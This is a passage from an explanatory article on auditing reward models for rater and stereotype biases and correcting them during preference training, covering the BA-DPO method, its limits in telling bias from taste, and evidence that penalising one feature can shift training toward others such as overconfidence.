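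This result depends partly on how the researchers posed the task. When they told InternLM2-7B to continue the text with one more sentence, the share of irrelevant choices fell from 56% to 13%, and the model began to favour stereotypes slightly overall. They ran this check only on the five main models, so OffsetBias-8B's preference might also change with a clearer instruction.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez also rescored identical inputs after changing the batch size, which is the number of texts the computer processes together. This reversed up to 4.3% of choices on StereoSet and 2–20% on WinoGender. An auditor should therefore rerun the reward model on the same items, as well as showing human raters some items twice. The study included no human judgements of the pairs and didn't trace where the leanings came from. But the family of the underlying language model predicted stereotype avoidance better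 than the reward model's benchmark rank did, which fits the earlier evidence that reward models inherit some of their leanings from the language models they are built on.

For the story-writing model, the auditor should report ornament separately for each genre. A reward model that favours ornate fantasy and penalises ornate comedy could look neutral when the genres are combined and still make the stories in both worse.

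### Separating a rater's leaning from the reward

If an audit does find an unwanted leaning, a developer can try to remove it during training. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, propose a version of DPO with an extra term for rater bias. The developer declares a feature, such as ornate prose, and the method assumes that

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ × [δ(A) − δ(B)]).

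Here δ is 1 for an ornate story and 0 for a plain one, and θₖ is rater k's leaning towards ornament. As in ordinary DPO, β times a log-probability ratio replaces the reward r. Training fits the policy and the bias terms together. The policy then generates stories without the bias terms.

The extra term changes how much each comparison affects the policy. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With the extra term and θ set to 1, a pair in which the ornate story beats the plain one has a weight of σ(−1), or 0.27, because the rater's leaning toward ornate stories already explains part of the result. A pair in which the plain story wins has a weight of 0.73. Pairs in which both stories are ornate, or both plain, keep a weight of 0.5.

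The pooled version uses one θ for all raters and needs no rater identifiers. The other main version combines a shared average with a separate deviation for each rater. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, under simple gradient descent, fitting an independent θ for each rater would slow learning of the average by a factor equal to the number of raters. Only the average matters for the policy, which has no access to rater identities and so can't represent individual deviations.

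They tested the method on two datasets. For the first, they signed the answers in 7,177 pairs with first names associated with women or men and with Black or White people. Sixty simulated raters with known biases then voted on the pairs. The second, MultiPref, has 30,847 choices by 227 real raters and is one of the few public preference datasets with rater identifiers. The declared feature for MultiPref was length, and an answer counted as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer in the pair.

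The table shows results for a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. "Removed" is the share of ordinary DPO's shift that a method eliminated.

| Method | Probability of a woman's name | Removed | Answer length in tokens | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | – | 289 | – |
| Ordinary DPO | 96% | – | 385 | – |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 55% | 89% | 341 | 45% |
| BA-DPO, average plus deviations | 54% | 91% | 335 | 51% |
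| Group-DRO | 93% | 8% | 390 | −6% |
| EM-DPO with MinMax-DPO | 92% | 9% | – | – |
| R-DPO | – | – | 311 | 77% |
| SamPO | – | – | 421 | −38% |

Group-DRO and EM-DPO address disagreement between raters, so they do little about a bias that most raters share. R-DPO and SamPO target length specifically. BA-DPO removed 81–83% of the shift in the racial association of names. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, it removed 93–95% of the shift for both kinds of name and about half of the increase in length.

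The results for names are the less demanding test, because the researchers generated the votes with the same formula that BA-DPO fits. Real raters may not add a constant bonus for a feature. The separate deviations closely matched the simulated raters' individual biases (correlations of 0.95 and 0.98), so they could help audit a pool of raters even though they barely changed the policy.

With real raters, the right amount of correction is unknown, since a longer answer is sometimes better. Ferrara and colleagues therefore also compared how accurately each trained model predicted raters' choices on pairs of answers that differed in the declared feature and on pairs that didn't. Ordinary DPO was 13 percentage points more accurate on pairs that differed in length than on pairs that didn't. BA-DPO reduced this gap to 0–2 points. R-DPO was 4 points less accurate on pairs that differed in length,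 which suggests that it overcorrected. But a gap of zero isn't necessarily right, because raters might agree more about pairs that differ in length for reasons unrelated to bias.

### Can the method tell a bias from a taste?

BA-DPO can't determine whether raters favour ornament out of bias or because it makes a story better. For example, two raters might judge many pairs that differ only in ornament, with rater 1 choosing the ornate version 70% of the time and rater 2 choosing it 45% of the time. In the formula, each percentage depends only on the sum of ornament's real value and the rater's bias, which is 0.85 for rater 1 and −0.20 for rater 2. Every row of the table gives these same sums, so every row fits both raters' votes perfectly.

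| Real value of ornament | Rater 1's bias | Rater 2's bias | Odds of ornate prose after ideal training at β = 0.1 multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.85 | −0.20 | 1 |
| +0.32 | +0.53 | −0.52 | about 25 |
| −0.20 | +1.05 | 0 | 0.13 |

The votes show that rater 1 leans towards ornament by 1.05 more than rater 2 does, but not which row is true. More votes would make the estimate of this difference more precise but wouldn't help to choose between the rows. Ferrara and colleagues prove the general result that, with enough overlap between raters, the data determine every difference between the raters' biases but not the average bias. They describe the remaining choice as normative.

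In practice, training settles this choice by default. It begins with the policy equal to the starting model and all biases at zero, and the shared leaning then moves mostly into the bias term. The result is close to the first row, where ornament has no value of its own and the policy stays about as ornate as the starting model. BA-DPO will therefore remove a preference the developer wanted to keep if readers do enjoy ornate stories, and it will leave the policy largely uncorrected if the starting model was already too ornate.

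A developer can also choose the outcome directly. Ferrara and colleagues took the model that ordinary DPO had biased towards certain names and trained it further, using a fixed offset and no raters, to make each group of names equally likely. Over three runs, the probability of a woman's name fell from 96% to 50%, and the probability of a name associated with Black people fell from 99% to 47%. The names the model wrote were less balanced. In one run, 69% of its signatures still had a name associated with Black women, although the probabilities were close to even.

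Equal shares are a plausible goal for names, but ornament has no equivalent, so the story developer can use the audit's target panel instead. If those readers choose the ornate version in 47% of counterfactual pairs, the value of ornament is ln(47/53), or about −0.12, and ideal training should make ornate prose somewhat rarer. Ferrara and colleagues similarly suggest setting the average with a few judgements from raters known to be unbiased. For a question of taste, the developer decides who those raters are by choosing the target population.

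The developer must also choose the feature, and a program must be able to detect it in the text. Adjectives are easy to count, but counting them doesn't distinguish a vivid description from a string of clichés. If the better stories contain more adjectives, the bias term may capture some of the effect of their quality.

### Checking what the correction did

A correction can succeed on the audit's own pairs and still fail after training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward that subtracted points for length. With the strongest penalty, the model's average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the confidence it expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels.

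Penalising length may have discouraged hedging, since cautious answers take more words. Removing one feature from the reward can push training towards another that also scores well, an effect Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Their penalty had a fixed size and applied even when length was useful, so a more careful correction might do less damage.

Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar shift with R-DPO, which targets length. At its published strength, answers fell sharply to 138 tokens, and the share with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO.

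Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only from a fixed set of audit answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof uses four starting models that share the same audit data and the same corrected reward. After training, one model improves cleanly, one improves but picks up another unwanted feature, one picks up such a feature without improving, and one gets worse. The audit data can't be used to tell them apart because the outcome depends on what each model tends to write.

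Averages over many prompts can also hide a failed correction. The researchers tested a published method for removing length bias on five reward models. Across all prompts together, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But training depends on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons four of the models now favoured shorter answers. Three of those four favoured shorter answers more strongly than they had favoured longer ones before the correction.

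Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to train a model briefly, or to pick the best of several answers, with at least two starting models from different families. They recommend then measuring changes in other features, including length, confidence and sycophancy, though this test covers only the features that developers choose to measure. They reviewed 30 published corrections, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

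For the story model, the developer would generate new stories before and after the correction and have the target readers compare them without knowing which is which. The developer would also check features that the correction wasn't supposed to change, such as length, sentimentality and how often a story ends with a moral.
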